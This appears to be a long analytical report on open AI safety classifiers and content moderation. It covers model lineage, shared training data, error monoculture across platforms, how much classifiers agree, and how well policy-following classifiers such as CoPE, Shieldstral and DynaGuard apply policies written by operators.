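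### New classifiers from old ones

A developer can also start from an existing classifier's weights. NVIDIA made its first Aegis model by training Llama Guard further on its own data with 13 risk categories, according to Stepanov and Smechov. *ThinkGuard* (2025) describes Aegis as behaving much like Llama Guard and attributes this to NVIDIA's training method, which adjusts only a small part of the model. Its evidence is sample outputs, which don't show how often the two models make the same mistakes. NVIDIA's later classifiers start from a general-purpose Llama model instead.

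Developers can also train a new classifier on an older one's labels without using its weights. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian company Quickium did this. The company gathered about 97,000 prompts from public datasets and labeled them with Llama Guard 3, making some corrections for datasets known to contain only harmful requests. It then trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels.

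The small models did about as well as Llama Guard 3 on text designed to fool classifiers, though Llama Guard did better on more straightforward prompts. On 600 harmless prompts, the smallest of Quickium's text-generating models wrongly flagged 3.8% and Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4.8%, a difference of about six prompts. A platform that installs one of these models gets close to Meta's judgments without downloading Llama Guard.

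Licences affect whose examples spread in this way. Quickium's commercial version could use only data licensed for commercial use. That included conversations collected by Anthropic and prompts from WildGuardMix, the Allen Institute for AI's training set for WildGuard. The two Brazilian Portuguese datasets had noncommercial licences, so a Brazilian company could not train its product on them.

The table shows what several later projects took from earlier ones.

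| Later project | What it reused | From |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (NVIDIA) | Weights | Llama Guard |
| TWGuard (Chunghwa Telecom) | Weights and hazard list | Llama Guard 3 |
| PolyGuard | Training examples and some labels | WildGuardMix and Llama Guard 3 |
| AprielGuard (ServiceNow) | Training examples | WildGuardMix |
| Opir | Training examples | NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 data and WildGuardMix |
| Quickium's classifiers | Labels, hazard list and training prompts | Llama Guard 3, AILuminate, WildGuardMix and others |

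WildGuardMix appears four times, which makes it as influential as Llama Guard among these projects. But developers can reuse examples without adopting the original categories. Opir has its own taxonomy, and NVIDIA trained Aegis on a longer list of categories than Llama Guard's.

### A list and a classifier that promote each other

Meta aligned Llama Guard 3 with an early MLCommons list partly to make classifiers easier to compare, hoping other developers would do the same.

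MLCommons had already used an adapted Llama Guard to evaluate chatbots in its trial benchmark. For AILuminate v1.0, Ghosh and colleagues considered Llama Guard again, along with WildGuard, Aegis, ShieldGemma and several general-purpose models. They wanted to use a group of models because a single evaluator might be biased towards chatbots from its own developer.

Like the training data, the final members of the jury are secret, so that developers can't put the same models in front of their chatbots as filters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Llama Guard is a member. If both Llama Guard and Aegis are members, the jury is less independent than it looks, because Aegis was derived from Llama Guard.

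Cruz Filho and colleagues' work shows how the list can then lead researchers to use the classifier. They adopted AILuminate's list because it is public, citable and allows comparison with other systems. They say they could not score ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian or WildGuard directly against their models, because those classifiers use different categories. Llama Guard 3 was easier to compare, and they chose it as the source of their labels after it scored highest in a trial of candidates. Its F1, averaged over the categories, was only 0.517, so its labels were far from perfect.

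Quickium adopted the list but merged its twelve hazards into seven, partly because some had too few training examples. It combined hate with defamation, and privacy with intellectual property. It also added leaks of confidential company information, which AILuminate does not cover.

Changes to the MLCommons list, such as the removal of prostitution, don't reach models that people have already downloaded. Microsoft's cloud catalogue still had the old wording for Llama Guard 3 in August 2025. Mozilla.ai's library supports Llama Guard 3 but deliberately leaves out Llama Guard 4, which needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include. The library's users therefore stay on the older model for a technical reason unrelated to norms.

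### Perspective API, an earlier shared score

Before Llama Guard, many websites and researchers relied on Perspective API, a free remote service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call it the "de facto standard for toxicity measurement" in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026). Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. The *New York Times* and Vox Media used it in their comment systems.

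Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it against other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data, and 18 were general critiques. Perspective's popularity led to further use because, once major tests included its scores, researchers needed the same scores to compare their results with earlier ones.

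Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to annotators required only rudeness or the likely effect, not both, so users who relied on the published definition were getting a broader one.

Some of the resulting errors affected particular groups. Early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. In a 2021 study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. The service also processed only the first 501 characters of a text, so a comment that turned abusive after a long polite opening could go undetected.

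These errors carried over into language models because Google, DeepMind and others scored large collections of training text with Perspective and removed whatever it flagged. Perspective wrongly flagged a good deal of African American English and writing by gay and transgender people, so the filtering removed a disproportionate share of that writing. Models trained on the remaining text had fewer examples of how these groups write to learn from.

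Researchers then used Perspective to grade models built this way. Some also used its scores both to train new classifiers and to test them. A classifier that corrected Perspective's mistakes would score lower on such a test than one that copied them.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without giving each version a number. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring another benchmark changed its ranking of 37 language models. Open weights avoid this problem because a downloaded model stays the same, though this also means its old mistakes remain.

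Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may have been worse. Perspective also beat academic hate speech classifiers in realistic tests, although its own results were poor.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a standalone tool. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, users of its Perspective plugin discuss switching to general-purpose language models. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but this archive can't score new text.

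Some of Perspective's norms will remain in use after it is gone. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation includes a warning that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

### Ten platforms and the same mistake

Suppose ten platforms each wrongly block 5% of harmless posts. A harmless post submitted to all ten is blocked 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times on average, whichever classifiers they use. If all ten run the same classifier with the same threshold, they block the same posts, so 5% of harmless posts can't appear anywhere. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten block a particular post is

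$$0.05^{10} \approx 0.0000000000001$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion.

The table shows what happens to a million harmless posts. In the middle row, all ten classifiers misclassify the same 2% of posts and make their other errors independently.

| Errors | Blocked by all ten | Blocked by at least one | Total wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | 50,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Partly shared | 20,000 | about 282,000 | 500,000 |
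| Independent | practically none | about 401,000 | 500,000 |

When errors are independent, more harmless posts are blocked on at least one platform, about 40% compared with 5% when errors are fully shared. But almost all of those posts can still appear on most of the platforms, whereas the 5% blocked by a shared classifier can't appear on any. The middle row shows that even a small overlap in errors leaves thousands of posts blocked everywhere.

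The same calculation applies to harmful messages that get through. Someone who finds a wording that the shared classifier misses can use it on all ten platforms.

Researchers call this situation monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied it in hiring. If two firms use the same ranking of candidates, the first hires the top candidate and the second has to take the next name on the list, even if the ranking placed that person too high. With its own method, the second firm might notice a good candidate whom the shared ranking placed too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that sharing an algorithm can lower the average quality of hires even when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. The result depends on firms competing for the same people. Platforms don't compete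 for posts this way, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at the people on the receiving end. They measure how much more often everyone fails the same person than chance would predict:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' separate failure rates}}$$

If two platforms each wrongly block 5% of posts and their errors are independent, they both wrongly block the same post 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, or 0.25%. If they share a classifier, they wrongly block the same 5% of posts. H is the actual rate of shared errors divided by the rate expected if errors were independent, so it is 1 in the first case and 0.05 / 0.0025 = 20 in the second.

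Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared parts raise H. They trained sets of models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In some sets, every model was trained on the same records. In others, each model was trained on separate records from the same source. Sharing records usually raised H but barely changed the models' average error rates, so an operator checking only accuracy would not have noticed. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, which means that comparing error rates by group could miss people whom every system fails.

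Sharing a starting model had mixed effects. On photographs, the failures of models that began with the same weights overlapped less than those of models trained from scratch on a narrow dataset. On text, overlap was highest when developers left the original weights unchanged and trained only a final layer. Retraining even a tiny fraction of the weights reduced the overlap about as much as retraining all of them. These results are a reason not to assume that every classifier built from Llama Guard makes Llama Guard's mistakes. However, the tests used older and much smaller models, and each model in a set had a different task.

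### Why the reassuring results from hiring may not apply

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the dangers of monoculture are exaggerated. They mainly argue that if there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, 10 people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which 10. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

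Moderation differs from hiring because platforms don't have a fixed number of places for posts. A classifier blocks whatever scores above the threshold. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, using different algorithms would get more people hired. They set this case aside because it assumes extra jobs. But it is the normal case for posts and chatbot prompts, so their argument about numbers doesn't apply to a shared classifier.

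Their argument that bias is easier to find and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions does carry over. If researchers discover that Llama Guard misclassifies a Tamil idiom, Meta can fix the error once instead of ten developers fixing it separately. But each platform would still have to install the corrected model, and the Llama Guard 3 examples suggest that old versions can remain in use for a long time.

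Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining several algorithms into one shared system, which could do at least as well as using them separately. AILuminate's jury is built on a similar idea. This approach would be harder for a small platform, which would have to pay to run several classifiers on every message.

### How far classifiers agree

Real classifiers probably fall between the extremes in the ten-platform example. Platforms that run the same weights, policy and threshold will make nearly identical decisions. It is unclear how much their decisions would still overlap if they chose different developers.

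In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences generated from templates. About 960,000 of the sentences were hateful and differed only in the target group and a few other details. The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, that six of the systems assigned to hateful sentences about two groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
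|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest score for one group and the second highest for the other, so the systems can't simply be ranked from strict to lenient. The systems agreed more about attacks based on race, gender or sexual orientation than about attacks based on education or personal interests. Part of the difference comes from how each system uses its scale, since a threshold of 0.5 would flag text scored at either 0.6 or 0.9. None of the seven systems is an open safety classifier, but the results are strong evidence that changing supplier can change what a platform blocks.

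*TRACE* (2026) found similar variety among 18 safety classifiers. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged harmless text far more often than they missed harmful text, while other classifiers mostly let harmful text through. A harmless message that ShieldGemma blocks may therefore pass another classifier.

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) shows that different models can give conflicting verdicts on the same post, and argues that this makes moderation arbitrary and harms free expression. A user who gets different answers from two platforms with the same written rules has a fair complaint, but can still post on the platform that allows the content.

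Despite this variety, classifiers from different developers can share mistakes. In Chance and Chang's test of reclaimed slurs, nearly every system did worse than random guessing on posts containing the n-word. General-purpose chatbots also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Forecasting is a different task, but the result shows that using models from three companies doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

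*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) makes the loss easier to picture. If n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68 in the study, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A developer who has ten similar models vote on training labels may get little more information than one model would provide.

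High agreement doesn't always come from shared parts, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out. Suppose half of a test's messages are easy and half are hard. Two unrelated classifiers get all the easy ones right and each misjudge a fifth of the hard ones. Each has an error rate of 10%, so the simplest calculation predicts that both will be wrong on 1% of messages. In fact, both will be wrong on 2%, because all their errors fall in the hard half:

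$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$$

H would be 2 even though neither developer copied anything. The reason makes no difference to someone whose post disappears from both platforms, but it does affect the remedy, because adding more developers won't help much with messages that all current models have difficulty classifying.

None of these studies reports H for open safety classifiers. Researchers could measure it with a fairly simple experiment: run the same harmless messages through Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma and the other classifiers, then compare the share that every classifier flags with the product of their false positive rates. Repeating this separately for easy and hard messages would show how much of the overlap comes from difficulty alone.

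### Small platforms and the growing choice

The best argument for shared classifiers is that a small platform may otherwise have no filter. Writing a policy, collecting examples and paying annotators costs more than a volunteer-run forum can afford. Even running an open classifier can be too expensive. Cruz Filho and colleagues note that current models generally need a graphics processor and take seconds per message without one. One of their small models takes about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and they could build it cheaply because Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels.

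For such a forum, a filter with somebody else's norms is often better than none, because threats and scams do real damage and nearly every community wants to block them. The argument is weaker for insults, sexual content and politics, where communities disagree more about what to allow. It also supports having a cheap classifier but doesn't require every forum to use the same one.

Llama Guard had few open competitors in 2023, but by 2026 Stepanov and Smechov could test Opir against eight other classifiers. These classifiers are less varied than their number suggests, because several share training examples, labels or weights. More variety need not mean lower quality. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Two platforms could therefore use different but equally good classifiers,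 and a user wrongly blocked on one might be allowed on the other.

### Is there a de facto standard?

Perspective API comes closest to fitting the term. For years, researchers usually measured toxicity with it, and even people who knew its faults used it to keep their results comparable. Whether the term fits outside research is less clear, because 500 million requests a day shows heavy use but not what share of platforms relied on it.

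The evidence supports calling Llama Guard a common starting point for safety classifiers, but not a universal standard. Developers have built on its weights and labels more than once, and its input format has become a common template. However, nobody has published a count of the platforms that run it, and its competitors give noticeably different verdicts.

The MLCommons list has a somewhat better claim to being a standard, because developers can use it with any model, but it does not yet determine what most platforms block. Meta, Chunghwa Telecom and Quickium share its vocabulary. Google, NVIDIA and Alibaba have their own lists, however, and even the developers who follow MLCommons use an old version or rearrange the categories.

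Better figures could change this assessment. Amazon and Microsoft presumably know how many of their cloud customers run Llama Guard, and how many of those change the default categories. Those numbers, if published, would be a much better measure of Meta's influence than download counts, though they would leave out platforms that run the model on their own machines.

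## Whether users can replace the built-in policy with their own

An operator that disagrees with a classifier's default norms has several options, from weakest to strongest: move the threshold, drop categories, choose how to treat a middle label such as "controversial", rewrite the policy, add examples, or retrain the model. The first three mostly select from judgments the model has already learned. The last three can in principle make the model apply a rule its developer never considered, though models vary considerably in how well they follow such rules.

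### Thresholds, categories and a middle label

Moving the threshold makes a classifier stricter or more lenient about everything at once, but it can't change which of two messages scores higher. Suppose a forum in Chennai allows swearing but bans caste insults, and its classifier gives a cheerful message full of swear words 0.8 and a caste insult 0.3. Any threshold low enough to block the insult also blocks the swearing.

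Dropping the profanity category would solve half of this problem, if the classifier has one and follows the list of categories it receives. Llama Guard does seem to follow the list, at least for categories it was trained on. Inan and colleagues gave it one category at a time, so the correct verdict on a harmful prompt from any other category was "safe". Only 89 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in Meta's dataset concerned self-harm. A model that flagged every harmful prompt regardless of the list would have had a precision of about 1% on that category, but Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.842. However, an operator can only drop a whole category, so this method can't allow sex education while keeping the rest of a category on sexual content.

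Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets operators choose how to handle borderline messages only. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines these as messages whose harmfulness depends on context or that some applications may treat as harmful and others as safe. In the training data, they are the examples that the Qwen Team's stricter and looser models labelled differently.

The choice of mode matters most on tests with many borderline messages. For the largest Qwen3Guard, switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 on OpenAI's moderation data from 68.8 to 81.3. On SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, two sets of plainly harmful prompts, it lowered F1 by about two points or less. Loose mode also did better in a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), averaging 87.1 against 78.9 and leading in all ten of the languages listed separately. But on RTP-LX, loose mode lost much of its protection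 outside English, so an operator can't pick a mode from published averages.

Qwen3Guard also names the category, so an operator could block controversial sexual content and allow controversial violence. But Alibaba determined through training which messages count as controversial. If Qwen3Guard labels an insult to a local saint safe, neither mode will block it.

### Giving Llama Guard somebody else's rules

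Inan and colleagues ran an early test of whether an operator could replace a classifier's policy just by changing its input. They ran the original Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset of 1,680 prompts, first with Meta's policy, then with OpenAI's categories and short descriptions, and finally with two to four examples added per category.

| Classifier and policy | AUPRC on OpenAI's data |
|---|---|
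| Llama Guard, Meta's policy | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard, OpenAI's categories with examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own moderation service | 0.856 |

Inan and colleagues concluded that prompting was an effective way to adapt the model and required few resources. But replacing the whole policy raised the score by only 0.010, and such a small change has two quite different explanations.

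The two policies may overlap too much for the choice between them to affect the results. The test checked only whether a prompt was unsafe in any category, and Meta's policy already covered every subject on OpenAI's list except harassment. Even a classifier that followed its policy perfectly would have given most prompts the same verdict under either list. There may also have been little room for improvement, since OpenAI's service, trained on similar data, scored only 0.856.

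A model whose scores barely depended on the new policy would have produced similar results. AUPRC makes this harder to detect because it depends only on the order of the scores. If OpenAI's policy had lowered every score by the same amount, it would have changed many verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 without changing the AUPRC.

Overlap is probably the larger part of the explanation, but not all of it, because the single-category results show that Llama Guard uses the list. Those results used Meta's own categories, though, and an unfamiliar rule is harder to follow. A better test would be a request for help growing cannabis, which violates Meta's policy but none of OpenAI's categories. A classifier that followed OpenAI's list would stop flagging the request, but the averages don't show whether Llama Guard did.

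Adding examples gained another 0.025, more than twice the gain from the new categories. The examples may have helped because they included harmless near-misses, which clarified hard cases that the policy's wording left open. But they also make the input longer. An operator with eleven categories would be adding 22 to 44 examples to every request.

Users can go further and retrain the classifier on their own labels. Inan and colleagues trained both Llama Guard and Llama 2, the model it is built on, on ToxicChat, a dataset with its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard matched Llama 2's performance with only a fifth of the training data, so having learned Meta's policy helped it learn another. Local projects such as TWGuard and AfriGuard have since shown that small teams can retrain classifiers too. However, a retrained classifier still has built-in norms, and changing the policy again may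 require new labels.

### How CoPE learned to follow contradictory policies

A policy-following classifier takes the operator's policy as input each time it runs, and its developer has trained it to apply policies that were not in its training data. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct way to train a classifier to do this. Its classifier has nine billion parameters and open weights. Chakrabarti and Willner work at Zentropi, which sells content-labelling tools.

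Suppose a post says that women can't drive. A broad policy on hate speech prohibits it, while a narrow one that bans only threats of violence allows it. CoPE's training data would include the post twice with opposite labels, each time alongside the relevant policy. A model that relied on what hateful posts usually look like would mislabel one of the two examples, so it has to use the policy.

Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They then wrote four stricter or more permissive versions of each. For some subjects they also made three to five smaller changes to every version, such as removing one protected group, which gave 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects.

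The team needed policies clear enough to have one right answer for each text. To check a draft, they had Claude 3 Opus reword it, then used a GPT-4-based tool from SafetyKit to label the same texts under both wordings. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. The team revised the policy and repeated the process until the F1 score between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. This saved a great deal of work, but reviewers would probably never have seen a text that GPT-4 misread in the same way under both wordings.

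The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on texts and policy versions held back from training. Ethos is an outside hate speech dataset.

| Subject | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 74 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 83 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – |

CoPE did well for its size, but most of these unseen policies were variations on ones it had trained on, in the same format and on the same subjects. On Ethos, the one outside test, its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrank from 17 points to one. A rule against blasphemy would differ much more from the training policies than a stricter or looser rule on hate speech would.

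Zentropi has since released newer versions and built a benchmark for what it calls policy steerability, or how well a model follows the rules it receives. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) reports a score of 0.766 for the latest model, up from 0.634 for the previous text model. The improvement is substantial, but Zentropi designed both the models and the test.

### Other policy-following classifiers

Mistral AI trained Shieldstral to tell similar harms apart, using harmless texts that a language model had rewritten to violate one category but not a closely related one. One rewritten text encourages somebody to set a house on fire while people are asleep. The training data pairs it with a question about physical violence, answered "yes", and a question about a neighbouring category, answered "no". About 4.4 million of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training samples are synthetic examples of this kind.

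For the test, Mistral AI wrote a separate list of 52 detailed categories and used different language models to generate the texts. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3 and gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1. In an ablation in *Shieldstral*, run on a separate validation set, a version trained only on public safety datasets scored 61.1, and adding the synthetic pairs raised this to 84.4.

Another step in the training may have made Shieldstral less able to follow unusual norms. Mistral AI used a language model to check the labels in the public datasets and removed examples where the model disagreed with the dataset. This must have removed many mistakes, but it would also have removed correct labels from any community whose norms differed from the model's. Those examples would best teach a classifier to apply norms other than its defaults.

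OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from models that reason in writing before they answer, so it can work through a policy clause by clause, though this makes each check slower. *Shieldstral* attributes the model's higher score to this reasoning, its larger size and the use of a separate policy prompt for each category. The comparison is fairly convincing because Mistral AI designed the test and its competitor's model scored higher. In *a new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, also calls the model "skillful at understanding different policies", but ROOST helped prepare the release.

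*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, used by the gaming platform Roblox. Roblox trained its model, Roblox Guard, on about 384,000 examples and kept each dataset's own categories instead of merging them into one list. It also added written reasoning to many examples and varied the order of the reasoning, verdict and category in the model's output, so that the model would not depend on one format.

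Roblox Guard scored an F1 of 79.6 on a test based on Roblox's own rules, which cover matters such as sending users to other websites and asking for donations. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5. Nandwana and colleagues present this as evidence that their model adapts to new taxonomies, but they generated about 45% of its training data from Roblox's policy, so the taxonomy was not new to the model. When they trained it without that data, the score fell to 20.3. Part of the drop may come from having fewer examples, but 20.3 is the better guide to how the method handles a policy absent from the training data.

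Results on other developers' policies are mixed. Roblox Guard scored higher than Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat (79.1 to 50.9) but lower on OpenAI's moderation data (70.3 to 79.4).

PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, is the smallest of these classifiers. According to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), it reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories at once, quickly enough for live chat. The announcement does not describe PolicyLM's training or report its accuracy on policies it was not trained on, so it offers little basis for comparing PolicyLM with the other classifiers.

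Several other developers make similar offers. NVIDIA invites users of *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* to "bring their own safety policy", and *SingGuard* lets operators narrow, expand or replace a default list of more than 80 risk types.

### When the policy contradicts the default

Most of these tests don't show whether a classifier will apply a policy that conflicts with its training. If a policy bans death threats and the classifier flags one, the result could come from either the policy or the training. A test can distinguish the two only if the policy allows something the classifier usually flags, or bans something it usually passes.

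Such tests are rare. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that Meta tested each Llama Guard model under the policy it was trained on. In June 2026, *SafePyramid* (2026) still called systematic testing of whether classifiers follow supplied safety rules "largely unexplored". An earlier benchmark, DynaBench, has rules such as "Never use emojis", which test whether a classifier follows the rules it is given but have little to do with safety.

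In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule in the supplied policy and deleted only that rule, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". They tested Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, with and without written reasoning, and DynaGuard, a classifier built to follow supplied policies.

| Model | "Safe" once the broken rule is gone | Accuracy, original rule order | Accuracy, rules reordered |
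|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard kept flagging almost two thirds of the conversations even after the policy stopped prohibiting them. It had the highest accuracy with the rules in their original order, so an ordinary accuracy test would have made it look like the best choice. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points.

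The general-purpose model's figure on the deletion test may overstate its performance. Its F1 with the complete policy was only 26.9, so it probably missed many violations, and a model that often labels content "safe" will tend to be right after the deletion. With reasoning, its F1 was 55.1, close to DynaGuard's 56.6, and it still did far better than DynaGuard on the deletion test. That comparison supports Li and colleagues' view that reasoning helps a model follow the policy. They were developing their own classifier to fix this weakness, and they didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard, CoPE or Shieldstral.

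The other evidence also suggests that classifiers only partly follow a user's policy. In Chance and Chang's test, telling ShieldGemma that reclaimed slurs were allowed corrected its verdicts only partly. Shieldstral's test requires the model to leave some plainly harmful texts unflagged, such as texts about kidnapping when the question is about physical violence, but no rule in the test redefines a harm or permits it. CoPE's contradictory policies do both, and its good scores suggest that this kind of training works, but Chakrabarti and colleagues report only averages, not how often a verdict changed when it should have.

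An operator can run the deletion test on its own policy with a few dozen messages that each break one rule, classifying each message once with that rule in the policy and once with it removed. If the verdicts stay the same, the classifier is applying its built-in norms.

### An asylum chatbot in English and Farsi

An operator's own policy can still produce different verdicts depending on the language it is written in. Roya Pakzad, a former Mozilla Foundation fellow, and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla.ai tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, each with a Farsi version. In one, an Iranian whose parents want to send money for school fees asks whether cryptocurrency would get around the banking problems caused by sanctions.

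Three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) each answered all 60 questions. Three policy-following classifiers then judged the 180 replies, once with the policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. FlowJudge and Glider score replies on five-point scales, and Pakzad and Nissani counted only differences of at least two points between the English and Farsi scores. The third classifier, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5-nano, gives only a yes-or-no result for whether a reply follows the policy.

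| Classifier | Replies judged differently under the Farsi policy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 3 of 180 | 2% |
| Glider | 78 of 180 | 43% |
| GPT-5-nano (average of three runs) | 27 of 180 | 15% |

These numbers should all be close to zero because the two policies mean the same thing. In the published results, GPT-5-nano rejected 11 of Mistral Small's 30 English replies under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one. Pakzad, who speaks Farsi and has researched migration, rejected none. Some of GPT-5-nano's changes could be random, since the study doesn't report how often its verdict changed between runs with the same policy.

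FlowJudge gave nearly everything a high score, which can make it look consistent. Pakzad rated Mistral Small's Farsi replies 3.55 out of 5 and its English replies 4.10. With the English policy, FlowJudge reversed that order, rating the Farsi replies 4.65 and the English replies 4.20. An operator that measured only consistency would have chosen FlowJudge and missed that Farsi speakers were getting worse replies.

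The classifiers' written explanations also contained unsupported claims. Glider criticised one reply for misdescribing people the reply never mentioned, and in another case assumed that the user was Syrian. Such inventions were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. The classifiers also confidently confirmed legal deadlines and contact details, although they could not look them up.

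This study was small, with one human judge, and its policy was difficult to apply. For example, the policy required replies to show awareness of "government hostility" and "border militarization", and careful readers could easily disagree about whether a reply does. CoPE's developers would probably have rejected such a rule as too vague. Still, the case for a custom policy is strong here. A chatbot that tells a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy could expose them to persecution, and there is no reason for a general list of hazards to prohibit that advice.

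### What a new policy leaves unchanged

Custom policies work best for rules that users can state plainly. For example, a hospital in India could add a sentence prohibiting replies that reveal the sex of a fetus, which a hospital in Canada could leave out.

The built-in meanings of vague words are harder to replace. If a school in Seoul bans "disrespect towards teachers", the classifier still has to determine whether using a teacher's first name is disrespectful, and it will draw on whatever its base model learned about teachers, mostly from other countries. The school can add that first names count, but it would then have to think of each further case itself. Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately left out rules that depend on the writer's intention or on whether a claim is true. Many disputed cases depend on one or the other, including reclaimed slurs and accusations against politicians.

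Users also can't teach a classifier a new language by writing a policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained and tested CoPE only in English, and they acknowledge that it is unvalidated for operators who work in other languages. FriendliAI lists twelve languages for Shieldstral, including Arabic, Japanese and Korean but no South Asian or African language. An operator in Chennai could write a few Tamil insults into its policy, but not every insult, spelling and joke that its users know.

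### Who can write and test a policy

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that these models turn a machine learning problem into a policy-writing problem, and that more people know how to write policies than how to do machine learning. They expect small communities to benefit most, such as those on Reddit, Discord and Bluesky that can't afford to train a classifier. This is plausible, since a volunteer moderator can edit a written policy but probably can't retrain a model.

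Writing a policy that works is harder than editing one. Chakrabarti and colleagues had help from two AI systems and expert reviewers over repeated drafts, and still call the process time-consuming. Pakzad and Nissani recommend concrete rules, examples of safe and unsafe replies in each language, and an instruction to flag uncertainty. Supplying all this requires someone who knows the community well.

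The operator also needs labelled messages of its own. If it tests a new policy on 100 harmless messages and the classifier flags five, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%, a difference that matters greatly on a busy service. The operator needs local data to set the threshold as well, because, as Zentropi notes, no calibration suits every platform.

Running a classifier now takes less computing power. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. CoPE also needs only one card, which its developers describe as consumer-grade, although their example, the L40S, is a model NVIDIA sells for data centres. Testing can still take too much time and memory, which is why Pakzad and Nissani ran FlowJudge and Glider only once each, even though they had just 180 replies to check.

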